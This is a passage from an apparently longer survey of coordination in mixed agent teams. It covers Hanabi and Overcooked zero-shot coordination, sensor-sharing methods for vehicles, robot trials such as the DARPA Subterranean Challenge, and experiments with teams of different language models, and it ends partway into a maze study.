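Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They must play cards in the right order, using a limited number of hints to each other, for a maximum score of 25 points. For each of four training methods, Hu, Lerer and colleagues trained 12 agents, using four network designs and three runs of each. They then paired every agent with the others trained by the same method.

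| Training method | With its training partner | With agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play agents scored about 90% lower when paired with agents they had not trained with. In one pair, one agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

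Other-play shuffled the five colours, so agents could not easily give one colour a private meaning. Card prediction, in which agents also learned to predict whether a card was safe to play or discard, raised their score with partners they had not trained with even more. Arbitrary uses of colour were therefore not the only problem, and agents also coordinated better when their training tied their behaviour more closely to the facts of the game.

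Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an agent trained using both additions and another with an earlier self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the first agent and 9.15 with the second. The test can't show how much of the improvement came from other-play, because it wasn't the only difference between the agents.

Other-play also needs a list of the game's symmetries, which are computationally hard to find, as Cui, Hu and colleagues note in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022). They instead train agents at each level to respond to agents one level below. Hu, Lerer and colleagues had tried a version of this without success, but Cui and colleagues trained all the levels together and got competitive results with unfamiliar partners.

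All of these agents play the same game with the same abilities. Physical differences between agents could make coordination easier, because they can remove symmetries. Two identical robots at a narrow door have no obvious way to decide which should go first. If one is much faster, letting it go first may be better for the team, and two designers could choose that rule independently. But both designers would need to know that the robots differ in speed.

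### Joining a team of strangers

An agent often won't know what its partner can do. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) challenged researchers to build an agent that can work efficiently and robustly with teammates it has never met, on tasks to which each can contribute. The teammates share a goal, but they may come from different developers, lack a common language and not fully know each other's sensors and abilities. This problem is called *ad hoc teamwork*. It differs from zero-shot coordination, a common name for the problem in the lever game, because an ad hoc agent may learn about its partners as they work, and those partners need not have prepared for strangers.

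Stone and colleagues propose comparing two candidate agents as follows:

1. Draw a task, and a team that can do it well enough, from a pool of possible teammates.
2. Remove one member at random.
3. Put each candidate in the empty place in turn and record the team's score.
4. Repeat with other tasks and teams, and compare the candidates' total scores.

The outcome depends heavily on the pool. If its members differ only in training history, a candidate has to work out their habits. In a mixed team it must also work out:

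- **what a partner can do**, such as whether the crawler fits through a gap;
- **what it can sense**, such as whether its microphone gives it any sign of the gap;
- **what it knows about its teammates**, such as whether it expects the drone to find a way round.

The same behaviour can have any of these causes. Suppose the crawler stops at a gap, and the ground robot considers two explanations equally likely: the crawler can't fit, or it can fit but waits half the time. After one stop, the probability that it can't fit rises to 2/3, and after three stops to 8/9. Going through once would prove that the crawler can fit, but no number of stops can prove that it can't. Meanwhile, the ground robot has to decide whether to wait, widen the gap or look for another route.

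Even when the abilities are known, the best action may depend on what a partner will learn from it. Stone and colleagues describe a problem with a "teacher" that knows the average payoff of every option and a "learner" that can choose only some of them. Suppose the drone can search the attic for a guaranteed reward of 11. Both robots can search the corridor for a guaranteed 4, or the cellar for a one-in-ten chance of 100. The crawler has tried the corridor and the cellar once each, found nothing in the cellar, and now searches whichever has given the better average result.

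The drone would earn 1 less on average by searching the cellar than by searching the attic. But if it found 100 there, the crawler would see this and switch to the cellar, where it would earn an average of 10 per turn instead of 4. With ten turns left for the crawler, the expected benefit is $0.1 \times 10 \times 6 = 6$, so the drone should search the cellar once. The drone can make this calculation only because it knows where the crawler can go and how it chooses.

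### Rotating partners among drones and observers

Hanabi might exaggerate the danger of private conventions, since so much of the game consists of hints. In *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, LeRoy and Kolb (2025) tested unfamiliar partners in the Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Challenge, a simulation with two drones and two observers. The drones chase moving targets, and when an observer spots a target, nearby drones can see it too.

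LeRoy and Kolb compared three ways of training:

- In **independent training**, called IPPO, each of the four agents had its own network and learned from its own observations and rewards.
- In **shared training**, the two drones used one network and the two observers used another.
- In **rotation**, each agent had three policies trained by different algorithms (PPO, DQN and A2C), and the program picked one of the three for each agent in every episode. After training, LeRoy and Kolb kept the PPO policies for comparison with IPPO.

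Each policy received 3 million training steps, so rotation took 9 million in total. For the test with an unfamiliar partner, the program replaced one randomly chosen policy in each episode with one trained separately with a different algorithm, Double DQN.

| Training | Score with familiar partners | Score with one unfamiliar partner |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | −4.20 ± 24.71 | 6.00 ± 35.93 |
| Independent | 125.06 ± 141.62 | 129.38 ± 153.70 |
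| Rotation | 153.38 ± 157.39 | 174.52 ± 180.29 |

The independently trained agents did no worse with an unfamiliar partner. LeRoy and Kolb conclude that these agents had learned the game itself rather than how to play with particular teammates. They suggest this happened because each agent's partners kept changing as they learned, which prevented it from relying on any one habit. This explanation is not enough by itself, because partners in Hanabi also change as they learn but still develop private conventions.

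The results don't establish whether rotation helped. It scored 45 points higher than independent training with the unfamiliar partner, but it also scored 28 points higher with familiar ones, so at most part of the advantage is specific to unfamiliar partners. LeRoy and Kolb say the difference is not statistically significant because the standard deviations are large and overlap. But with enough tests, a difference between averages can be reliable even when scores vary widely. If the standard deviations describe variation between independent episodes, a little over 100 episodes per method would make a gap of 45 points significant. The paper doesn't give the number of test episodes or training runs, so readers can't tell whether the difference is significant.

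The test also makes an unfamiliar partner fairly easy to work with. Only one of the four agents was new, and the other three had trained together. The new agent had the same body as the one it replaced, so its teammates had to deal with different habits but not different abilities. An observer helps a drone by revealing a target, so the drone doesn't have to interpret a signal. Double DQN is closely related to DQN, which rotation used in training, so rotation's higher score may partly reflect a familiar style of partner. We can learn little about conventions from the shared networks, since they never learned to play well even with familiar partners.

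The study is therefore evidence that private conventions are not inevitable in a mixed team, at least when members can help one another without agreeing on signals. To support a broader claim, researchers would need to combine agents from several independent runs, replace more than one agent at a time, and use tasks where a misunderstanding seriously hurts the team's performance.

### Populations of unequal partners

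Larger two-player experiments do find a benefit from varied partners. *Heterogeneous Multi-agent Zero-Shot Coordination by Coevolution* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks put onions in pots, wait for the soup and deliver it for a shared reward. In some of the study's kitchens, the cooks have different abilities or can reach different things.

*Population-based training* prepares an agent for unfamiliar partners by training it with many partners. One earlier method, Fictitious Co-Play, trains several partners by self-play and saves copies from early, middle and late in training, so that the agent also practises with less skilled partners. But in self-play a single policy plays both cooks, so it has to learn both jobs if the cooks have different ones.

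Xue and colleagues' method, MAZE, keeps a separate population of agents for each cook. In every round, it pairs each agent with a random partner, then trains both to earn reward while acting differently from others in their population. It also stores past partners in an archive and selects a varied group of them for the next round. After training, the agents in the population vote on each action.

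To isolate the effect of changing partners, Xue and colleagues also trained a version in which each agent kept the same partner. The scores below are from tests with a program trained to imitate people.

| Kitchen | Difference between the cooks | Same partner | Random partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped room | one can handle only onions | 69.5 | 118.6 |
| Asymmetric advantages | each is better placed for different jobs | 43.5 | 112.0 |
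| Asymmetric advantages 2 | as above, but more strongly | 60.4 | 111.5 |
| Forced coordination | one supplies ingredients, the other cooks and delivers | 18.3 | 25.0 |

Random pairing also had the better average rank across all partners and kitchens, 1.56 compared with 3.31. But in the second kitchen, agents trained with random partners scored 142.6 with a self-play partner, while agents that had kept one partner scored 207.0.

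Across four kinds of test partner, MAZE had an average rank of 1.69 among six methods, and the next best had 3.00. The comparison slightly favors MAZE because one kind of partner came from a separate run of MAZE. In the third kitchen, MAZE scored 381.4 with that partner, more than twice any other method's score. With the program that imitated people, MAZE had a smaller lead in the third kitchen, 111.5 to 79.0, and no significant lead in the fourth.

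These results make it harder to generalise from LeRoy and Kolb's. In Overcooked, the unfamiliar partner is half the team, and one cook's delay can leave the other with nothing to do. But an agent trained by MAZE always plays the same cook. Its test partners have unfamiliar habits and bodies unlike its own, though they have the same abilities as its training partners.

### When a partner sees more

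*Open and real-world human-AI coordination by heterogeneous training with communication* (Guan, Xue and colleagues, 2025) adds differences in sensing. Its benchmark, ORCBench, consists of Overcooked kitchens and an emergency rescue game. Three "masks" hide different parts of the scene, though in Overcooked all three hide the number of onions in the pot and the location of finished soup.

The first experiment compared MAZE with four other population methods in two kitchens. MAZE had the best average rank with and without a mask. Every method did worse when the mask hid information, and practice with varied partners did not make up for the loss. With a partner trained by MAZE in the asymmetric kitchen, the mask cut MAZE's score from 334 to 169 and that of Fictitious Co-Play from 331 to 54.

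Guan and colleagues' own method, HeteC, builds on training with separate populations. It mixes different kinds of partner, reuses frozen copies of earlier ones, and gives the partner a channel to send information to the AI agent. When everything was visible, HeteC and MAZE did about equally well overall. HeteC scored higher in every Overcooked test with a mask, often by a wide margin. In the rescue game, it had no consistent advantage under the first mask but a clear one under the third.

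Guan and colleagues added communication to MAZE and tested it in Overcooked's asymmetric kitchen under the first mask. Most of the improvement came from the communication channel.

| Partner's training | MAZE | MAZE with communication | HeteC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 3.6 | 129.1 | 141.5 |
| MEP, a population method that rewards variety | 5.7 | 244.0 | 248.4 |
| MAZE | 6.9 | 329.9 | 360.3 |

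Communication alone accounted for 91% to 98% of HeteC's gain over MAZE in these tests. HeteC's other changes added 4 to 30 points, and for the first two partners this increase was well within the variation in scores.

HeteC kept its advantage with human partners. In the asymmetric kitchen under the second mask, it scored 342.5, compared with 207.5 for MAZE and 147.5 for MEP. When nothing was hidden, HeteC and MAZE scored nearly the same, at 352.5 and 342.5.

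This is useful evidence for designers that a mixed team can overcome a difference in sensors if its members can exchange what they know. It is weaker evidence about working with a stranger whose sensors are unknown, because the agent has a channel made for that exchange. The drone and the crawler may have no such channel if different companies built them. CoGrid's *Overcooked V2* is a harder test, in which only one cook can see the recipe and the other must infer it from messages or its partner's behavior.

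### New people and new kitchens

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports one of the strongest recent results with unseen partners. Its method, SBC, trains an agent with varied partners that play suboptimally. The paper tested SBC agents in Overcooked with real people and with programs that imitated them. The agents scored higher, collided with people less often per delivery and received higher ratings for how smoothly they worked together. The differences in collisions and ratings, averaged over five kitchens, were statistically significant.

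The partners in this study differed in habits and skill. Both cooks have the same actions in the standard game, although the kitchen's layout may put different things within each cook's reach. The study therefore shows progress with unfamiliar behaviour, including that of people, but does not test whether an agent can discover that a new partner lacks an ability the agent expected.

Coordination is much harder when the kitchen changes along with the partner. *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (2024) argues for testing both together, because a narrow passage or an uneven layout can change how two cooks need to coordinate. An agent that works well with strangers in one kitchen may have learned a way of sharing the work that suits only that kitchen. The current methods tested in the paper failed to produce agents that coped well with new kitchens and unfamiliar partners.

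*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues) still describes smooth coordination with people as a significant open problem, and proposes Hanabi as a test for it. Researchers have also begun to use Hanabi to test how language models coordinate with unfamiliar partners, as in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026).

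## Trials with physical robots and vehicles

A simulator can hide part of a kitchen from one of two agents, but both still receive their observations in the same format. Physical sensors produce different kinds of data and make errors, and a robot's body limits where it can go. Trials with robots and recorded traffic show that mixed teams can work under these conditions, though often because engineers removed a difference between the agents beforehand or a person made the main decisions.

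### Why two vehicles cannot simply merge their maps

A car behind a lorry may miss a cyclist that an oncoming car can see, so both would benefit from sharing what they perceive. They could exchange raw sensor data, but this takes a lot of bandwidth. Detections, usually boxes around objects, need very little bandwidth and work with any sensor, but they leave out detail and become unreliable when the sender misjudges its own position. Many recent systems exchange *feature maps* instead.

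A feature map is a grid of the surroundings seen from above. A neural network called an encoder turns the sensor data into a list of numbers for each cell, and a second network, the detector, turns those numbers into boxes around objects. To combine two maps, the receiving car shifts and rotates the sender's map to line up with its own, then merges the cells that cover the same place.

The meaning of the numbers, however, depends on how each encoder and its detector were trained. A lidar measures distance with laser pulses, so its encoder starts from shapes and positions. A camera records colour and texture, so its encoder has to estimate depth. The two maps may describe the same car with completely different numbers, and averaging those would give a meaningless result.

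Liu, Chao and Chen (2026), in *Linking Modality Isolation in Heterogeneous Collaborative Perception*, measured how merging unaligned maps affects object detection in simulated traffic. They used a strict version of average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms. A predicted box counts as correct only if its overlap with the true box is at least 70% of the area the two cover together. A lidar car scored 68.3 alone, 66.0 when it merged its map with an unaligned one from a camera car, and 61.6 when its partner had the same kind of lidar but a different encoder. Cars with identical sensors may therefore be unable to share maps if different companies trained their networks.

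### Teaching a new sensor type the existing format

Lu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *An Extensible Framework for Open Heterogeneous Collaborative Perception*, proposed HEAL, a method that lets a new type of vehicle join a group without retraining the vehicles already in it. It works as follows:

1. Vehicles of one type train together. A fusion network merges their maps, and for each cell it gives more weight to the map that seems more likely to show an object there. If two maps score 2 and 0, for example, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. A detector reads the merged map.
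2. The owner of a new vehicle type takes a copy of the fusion network and detector, freezes both, and attaches its own encoder.
3. The owner trains only the encoder, using data from single vehicles of the new type. The frozen detector finds objects only in maps like those it learned to read, so the encoder learns to produce such maps.
4. Vehicles of both types can now exchange maps. Each further type repeats steps 2 and 3.

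Lu and colleagues started with one lidar car in simulated traffic and added three other types of car. The table shows the strict score after each addition. HM-ViT is an earlier method that trains all the types together.

| Latest addition | No sharing | Sharing boxes | HM-ViT | HEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera car | 60.6 | 59.9 | 64.6 | 72.6 |
| Car with a coarser lidar | 60.6 | 68.5 | 74.3 | 81.2 |
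| Car with another camera system | 60.6 | 68.5 | 75.5 | 81.3 |

Adding the first camera car raised HEAL's score by 12 points, whereas sharing boxes with that car was slightly worse than not sharing at all. Adding the last car barely raised the score, perhaps because most test scenes had fewer than four vehicles. When Lu and colleagues left out the alignment in steps 2 and 3, the final score dropped from 81.3 to 66.2. Training each new type took about three hours with HEAL, while training all four with HM-ViT took more than a day.

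CodeAlign, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, translates between existing encoders, whereas HEAL requires the owner to retrain a whole encoder for every new type. Each vehicle type first learns a codebook of 16 typical cell descriptions, so that it can describe any cell by the number of the closest entry. The sender then trains a translator to predict the matching entries in the receiver's codebook from its own map. During training, the receiver's frozen detector processes the translated map, and the translator is adjusted until the detector finds the right objects. On the road, the sender would transmit only the entry numbers, which cuts a message from 32 MB to about 0.03 MB.

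Neither method needs recordings in which both vehicle types appear together, which is useful because companies usually collect data separately. Liu and colleagues trained one fusion network on separate recordings from a vehicle type with lidar and a vehicle type with cameras. Its strict score was 65.7, compared with 80.9 when the recordings showed both types in the same scenes.

The two methods were compared in simulated traffic and on DAIR-V2X, recordings from real roads in which a car and a roadside unit observe the same scene. The scores are again strict ones.

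| Who shares | No sharing | Sharing boxes | HEAL | CodeAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated: two lidar cars with different encoders | 68.3 | 79.3 | 86.2 | 85.6 |
| Simulated: lidar car and camera car | 68.3 | 62.4 | 71.7 | 72.1 |
| Simulated: the same pair and another lidar car | 68.3 | 68.5 | 79.9 | 77.7 |
| Real roads: lidar car and roadside lidar | 4.7 | 1.5 | 44.8 | 57.8 |
| Real roads: lidar car and roadside camera | 4.7 | 1.0 | 41.1 | 45.5 |

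A second lidar helps much more than a camera, even after alignment. In the simulation, CodeAlign is about as accurate as HEAL, with about a twelfth as many parameters to train for three vehicles. On the real recordings, CodeAlign is clearly more accurate than HEAL. Sharing boxes does badly here partly because the score is strict. When an overlap of 30% was enough, sharing boxes between the simulated lidar and camera cars scored 84.5, compared with 82.5 for HEAL, so a driver who only needs to know that something is behind the lorry may not need feature maps.

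These figures depend heavily on the test conditions. On the same road recordings, Lu and colleagues found that HEAL led the best earlier methods by much less, as little as 0.4 points when the partner was a camera. *INTACT* (2026) has a car query its partner about particular places, so the car doesn't need the partner's whole map. It also limits how much the answers can change the car's own map.

These vehicles learn only to pool information. None of them changes course because of what another one saw, and the real data are recordings, so the vehicles don't have to react to one another. *Embodied Team Intelligence in Multi-Robot Systems* (Seraj, 2022) describes teams whose robots do act on shared information and differ even more in their sensors. Some can only sense and others can only act, as when scouts locate a wildfire for robots that fight it. The scouts learn where to look, while a hand-designed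 controller governs how the robots move to support the others. Seraj reports that the combination worked in physical experiments, but the summary gives no figures.

### Two robots in a corridor

A team can also be mixed because its members behave differently. Bettini and colleagues tested this with two identical ground robots at opposite ends of a corridor wide enough for only one. Each had to reach the other's end, and two recesses in the middle allowed one robot to pull aside. The robots exchanged their positions and velocities, and they shared one reward.

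The researchers trained one pair of robots with a shared network and another with separate networks. In simulation, both pairs learned to pass each other, but the separate networks needed about 20 rounds of training and the shared one about 300. After training, every simulated test run finished within 15 seconds. On the physical robots, the pair with separate networks did as well as in simulation, while the pair with the shared network finished only 5 of its 10 runs within 60 seconds.

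The shared policy failed because it relies on the robots' velocities to determine which one gives way. Their positions alone are not enough, since the robots are mirror images of each other. Real velocity estimates are noisy, and a small error could make the robot that was giving way appear to be the one going first. The two would then swap roles, sometimes repeatedly, and zigzag near the recesses until one got through or time ran out. With separate networks, one robot always gives way, whatever the velocity readings.

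Bettini and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations with physical differences between the robots:

- **Different weights.** A heavy and a light robot earned reward for the speed of the faster one, minus the energy they used, so the heavy one should stay still. The shared policy managed this by having both push off and then letting the faster one continue. With noisy readings, it sometimes moved the heavy robot instead.
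- **An unbalanced load.** Two robots carried a bar with a weight towards one end through a gap. With moderate noise during training, separate networks succeeded more than 80% of the time and the shared network less than 40%.
- **Different sizes.** A large and a small robot, joined by a bar, had to pass through a large and a small gap. The shared network never succeeded, even without noise, because nothing in the robots' observations revealed which of them was larger.

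These results are good evidence that a role inferred from noisy readings can be fragile. They are weaker evidence against shared networks in general, because the shared network did not receive each robot's index. With an index, it could have made the same robot give way every time, and a memory of the last few seconds might have stopped the robots from swapping roles. Bettini and colleagues argue that an index works poorly when a network must learn many roles, but the corridor has only two. The ten physical runs also seem to come from one trained pair of each kind, so they are little guide to how much the result would vary with repeated training.

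In the later simulations by Amir and colleagues, agents that shared a network could divide up roles once they sensed each other. In the corridor trial, the robots' sensing also had to be accurate enough to keep the roles stable. Fixed roles can fail too, because two robots that had each learned to go first would block the corridor. The coordination in this trial was learned, but a conventional controller on each robot carried out the movements.

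### Walking, driving and flying underground

The largest of these trials was the Subterranean Challenge, a three-year robotics competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the final, held in a cavern in Kentucky in September 2021, each team had 60 minutes to find 40 objects, such as backpacks, mobile phones and mannequins representing survivors. Teams scored a point for each object they reported with the correct type and a position within 5 metres of the true one. Only one person per team, the supervisor, could communicate with the robots.

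Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues (2022), in *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge*, give the scores and describe the teams' robots.

| Team | Types of robot | Points |
|---|---|---|
| CERBERUS | walking, flying, wheeled | 23 |
| CSIRO Data61 | walking, flying, tracked | 23 |
| MARBLE | walking, wheeled | 18 |
| Explorer | walking, flying, wheeled | 17 |
| CoSTAR | walking, flying, wheeled, tracked | 13 |
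| CTU-CRAS-NORLAB | walking, flying, wheeled, tracked | 7 |
| Coordinated Robotics | flying, wheeled, tracked | 2 |
| Robotika | wheeled | 2 |

CERBERUS won the tie because it scored its last point earlier. The table does not show that more variety helps. MARBLE beat two teams that had twice as many types of robot. Robotika, which used only one type, did badly, but it and Coordinated Robotics funded themselves, while DARPA funded the other six teams.

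Even the winning team's score depended less on its mix of robot types than one might expect. Its four walking robots, all the same basic model, scored all 23 points. The wheeled robot helped by carrying a radio link to the junction where the course split into tunnel, urban and cave sections. With 18 minutes left, the team launched a drone to explore the upper part of the cave, but it flew into the roof space of the starting area because nobody had been able to mark that space as off limits. A safety pilot had to land it.

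### Who assigned the tasks

On team CERBERUS, a human supervisor decided where each robot should go. He sent one walking robot to the tunnel, one to the urban section and two to the cave, and each planned its own route. He let them leave radio range for 5 to 13 minutes at a time before turning back. The robots received no data from one another, so two of them could report the same object. Some of their walking skills came from machine learning, but the supervisor divided the work between them.

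CSIRO Data61's robots divided much of the work among themselves. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, explain that the robots bid for each task, and the one in the best position with the right equipment took it. For example, if the task is to look down a vertical shaft, a drone some distance away should outbid a tracked robot at the edge. The robots also exchanged maps, so any of them could take over a passage that another had left unexplored, and one could carry another's data back to base. The supervisor could assign a task directly or mark an area as a priority. Engineers designed these rules instead of having the robots learn them.

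CSIRO also avoided the problem of unlike sensors. *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021) describes the team's approach as different bodies with the same sensing abilities. According to *Deploying COTS Legged Robot Platforms into a Heterogeneous Robot Team* (2021), a common sensor pack let the team add walking robots bought from other manufacturers. This is a sensible choice for anyone who can equip the whole team, but it means CSIRO's result provides evidence about differences in body and very little about differences in sensing.

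The two teams tied, and they also differed in their robots, software and luck, so the final does not show whether a supervisor or a bidding system assigns tasks better.

### How much depended on the supervisor

Human attention was scarce in every team. CERBERUS scored no points between minutes 15 and 33, while its supervisor dealt with a backlog of reports. One robot had sent 30 carbon dioxide reports in five minutes because the team had set its alarm to trigger at half the official concentration. Switching to another robot could take several seconds because the supervisor had to request that robot's map before giving it a new goal. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) reports that MARBLE's supervisor took manual control five times and that 7 of the team's 18 points came from images in the robots' video feeds.

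CoSTAR had already warned in *NeBula* (2021), an account of its earlier runs, that a single supervisor becomes a bottleneck for a large mixed team, and had described a software assistant that takes over some of the supervisor's work. *Capability-aware Task Allocation and Team Formation Analysis for Cooperative Exploration* (2024) includes the supervisor's limited capacity in its planning model. In a case study of the final, the model did not send out all seven robots at once, so that the supervisor could step in if one got into difficulty.

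Robinson and colleagues ran 16 outdoor search missions with CSIRO's system, some with a human operator and some without, to find out what the operator contributes. Teams with an operator found more objects, covered more ground and went longer between safety incidents. But they were slower to respond to information from the robots, and in routine conditions the two kinds of team scored about the same. Operators mostly let the robots bid for tasks, and stepped in to direct them to promising areas or through places where the robots tended to make mistakes. With this system, at least, a mixed team could coordinate without a person when little went wrong. The robots and software date from around 2021, and newer ones may need less help.

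### Where coordination broke down

Tranzatto and colleagues describe the winner's failures in detail. Obstacles appeared behind two robots and blocked their way back. One robot was within radio range, so the supervisor noticed and gave it a new task. The other was out of range and stayed stuck for the rest of the run, and the supervisor did not know it was still working.

The team also tried to combine the four robots' maps into one. The software matched camera images from different robots, but a long white corridor had almost nothing to match, and the combined map became distorted. Correcting it took so much computation that the supervisor mostly used each robot's own map instead. The combined map was better when the team reprocessed the data afterwards with more time. One robot's average position error was then 0.36 metres, compared with 1.29 metres when the team reprocessed that robot's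 data alone. These four robots had much the same sensors, so shared perception can be too slow to use even in a homogeneous robot team.

Some failures were unrelated to teamwork between robots. One walking robot kept trying to pass between two construction cones because its exploration software proposed the route again each time its navigation software rejected it. A different teammate or better task assignment would not have fixed that.

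### One owner and one goal

The robots in each of these trials worked for one team towards one result, even when different manufacturers had built them. The corridor robots shared a reward. The eight underground teams took turns on the course, so no robot had to cooperate with one from another team. HEAL and CodeAlign let owners keep their sensor data private, but rely on them to supply the networks others need and to send honest maps.

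CSIRO's bidding system also assumes that the robots share the team's goal, and so have no reason to misstate how well they could do a task. The search team's crawler loses reward for spending charge, so it would do better to claim that the basement was too far away and leave the trip to the ground robot. Paying the crawler for the trip would raise Myerson and Satterthwaite's problem, because only the crawler's owner knows what the trip costs.

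## Experiments with teams of different language models

Language models can read each other's text, so a developer can put models from several companies into one team without training anything. Robots with different sensors, by contrast, can't share data until engineers align it. Mixing language models is a form of ad hoc teamwork, because the members have usually never trained together. In these experiments, a homogeneous team consists of copies of one model, and a mixed team contains different models. The agents work towards a common result in all but one test, which includes a saboteur.

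The performance of mixed teams depends heavily on the task. When two models solve a puzzle by talking, a mixed pair does better than the average of the two models when each is paired with a copy of itself. In a survival game where several agents must act at the right moment, mixed teams do worse than the average of their members' single-model teams. A different partner helps most on tasks where identical agents keep interfering with each other.

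### Three baselines

Suppose two copies of model A complete 90% of a set of tasks, two copies of model B complete 30%, and A and B together complete 65%. The mixed pair scores slightly above the mean of the two same-model pairs, which is 60%, but far below the two copies of A. Whether mixing appears to help or hurt therefore depends on which of these comparisons a researcher reports.

The *best-member* baseline, 90%, is right for a developer who can use copies of A. The *mean-member* baseline suits someone who has to use both models, perhaps because two companies each bring their own. With two copies of each model, that person can form two mixed pairs, which complete 65% on average, or two same-model pairs, which average 60%. The *weakest-member* baseline, 30%, helps detect a clash between the models. If A and B together completed only 20%, B's weakness could not explain it, because two copies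 of B do better.

A mixed team's expected score also depends on how the task combines the members' efforts. If one capable member is enough, the team should score close to its best member. If every member must do its part, the team should score close to its weakest member, even when the models understand each other perfectly. These cases correspond to the maximum and the minimum in Amir and colleagues' theorems. A mixed team may therefore score below the mean only because one member is weak.

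Some studies compare a mixed team with a single model working alone. The difference they measure includes the burden of communicating, which a team of copies of one model also has.

### How many opinions a team is worth

The simplest way to use several models is to ask them all the same question and take the most common answer. This works well if their errors are independent, but models often make the same mistakes, and they tend to agree even more after they have read each other's answers. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), Bertalanič and Fortuna calculate how many independent opinions a team of $N$ agents is worth:

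$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho_N}, \qquad \rho_N = c\,N^{-\beta}$$

Here $\rho_N$ measures how much the agents agree, from 0 for independent answers to 1 for full consensus. The constants $c$ and $\beta$ describe how agreement changes as the team grows. If $\beta$ is zero, agreement stays the same and the effective team size cannot exceed $1/c$. If $\beta$ is between zero and one, the effective size keeps growing, but more slowly than the team.

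Copies of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, reached this ceiling almost immediately. When they debated hard multiple-choice questions, $\beta$ was about 0 and $c$ was 0.85, so thirty agents were equivalent to $30/(1 + 29 \times 0.85)$, or about 1.2 independent opinions. On arithmetic problems with free-form answers, thirty debating copies were equivalent to about 1.8. Copies that reconsidered their own answers without seeing anyone else's were equivalent to about 6.

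The copies also gained little accuracy from seeing each other's answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna ran a version of the debate in which each agent saw only its own earlier answer, and another in which it saw answers to unrelated questions. Reconsidering alone raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points, and accuracy after real debate differed from that by no more than 3 points. Much of the benefit credited to debate between copies may therefore come from answering the question a second time.

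The mixed teams had 3 to 30 agents, split equally among Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B. The formula that described homogeneous teams also described these mixed teams. Mixing the models also lowered $c$. Of the changes tested, including changes to how the agents communicated, only mixing the models freed a team from the hard ceiling.

A made-up example shows why. Suppose agreement is 0.85 between copies of one model and 0.5 between different models. In a team of thirty with ten copies of each of three models, 300 of the 435 pairs contain two different models, so average agreement is about 0.61. The team is worth 1.6 opinions, compared with 1.2 for thirty copies of one model. Adding more copies of the same three models would hardly help, because average agreement would level off at about 0.62. The formula gives a ceiling whenever agreement stays above some positive level, so it seems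 safer to conclude that mixing models raises the ceiling than that it removes it.

The formula fits every condition with an $R^2$ above 0.99, but this is weak evidence for it. The curve has to start at 1 for a single agent and usually falls steeply, so many two-parameter curves would fit well. Predicting the efficiency of larger teams is a better test. With constants estimated from teams of up to five, the formula's predictions for teams of up to thirty had an average error of at most 12% across the three model families.

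More variety also does not guarantee better answers. Thirty agents that each give a different wrong answer have a large effective team size but are useless. On the arithmetic problems, teams without debate gave more varied answers, but the extra variety was mostly in the wrong answers. When Bertalanič and Fortuna measured whether the agents were right or wrong together, every condition again hit the hard ceiling.

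### Teams that know who the expert is

A majority vote gives every member equal weight, but in a discussion, members could defer to whoever knows most. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this. Each four-member team discussed a problem for four rounds without assigned roles and then voted.

The main measure is how far the team's score falls below its best member's, as a share of the best member's score. On five question-and-answer benchmarks, teams of models such as Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and o4-mini fell short by 6.3% to 41.1%. If the best member answered 80% of the questions correctly, the team would answer between 47% and 75% correctly.

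To find out why, Pappu and colleagues split the shortfall into two parts. The first is how much a team improves when told who its expert is, which measures the failure to identify the expert. The second is the remaining gap between the informed team and the expert working alone, which measures the failure to use what the expert knows. The second part was larger. Even with prompts optimised to encourage deference, the informed teams did not match their experts. Groups of people usually do match their best member once they know who it is, according to psychology studies that Pappu and colleagues cite.

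The transcripts suggest that the models compromise. Suppose a team is ranking items to save from a sinking yacht, and the expert ranks an item first while the other three members rank it fifth. Averaging these positions puts the item fourth, so the team gains very little from having an expert. Teams that compromised more did worse, and larger teams diluted the expert's opinion further. But compromising also meant that a member instructed to sabotage the team did little damage.

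The failure also occurs in teams of identical models. In the yacht task and two similar ones, the researchers made one agent an expert by giving it the relevant facts. They ran teams of four Claude 3.5 Haiku agents, teams of four GPT-4o-mini agents, and teams with two of each. All three kinds of team fell short, although the agents in the single-model teams differed only in what they had been told.

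One of the three tasks is a *hidden profile*, a classic test in which the facts that everyone has point to the wrong choice. The team must pick the best of four candidates for student president. Each agent gets the shared facts plus some of its own, and the team can identify the best candidate only by combining all the private facts, so a team that mostly discusses the shared ones will choose badly. Pappu and colleagues cite a separate benchmark of 65 such tasks on which leading models also failed, in ways that resemble the failures of human groups.

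These results are a good reason to use the best member alone when a developer can tell which one it is. They are weaker evidence about the effect of mixing models, because the best member is a high standard for comparison. The standard is even higher if the expert can change from question to question, a case the researchers also considered. For example, two models that each answer 70% of questions correctly, with independent errors, produce at least one correct answer 91% of the time. But the team would have to know which answer to trust, and on many questions neither model could tell.

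### Two halves of a maze

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) gave two agents a task that neither could finish alone, whereas any member could have answered alone in the voting experiments. Each agent received a map of the same 6 × 6 maze with about half the cells hidden, and the two maps together showed every cell. The agents had to agree on every move before making it, and they could communicate however they liked for up to 50 turns. Another model then extracted the agreed route from the transcript, and a program checked it against the real maze.

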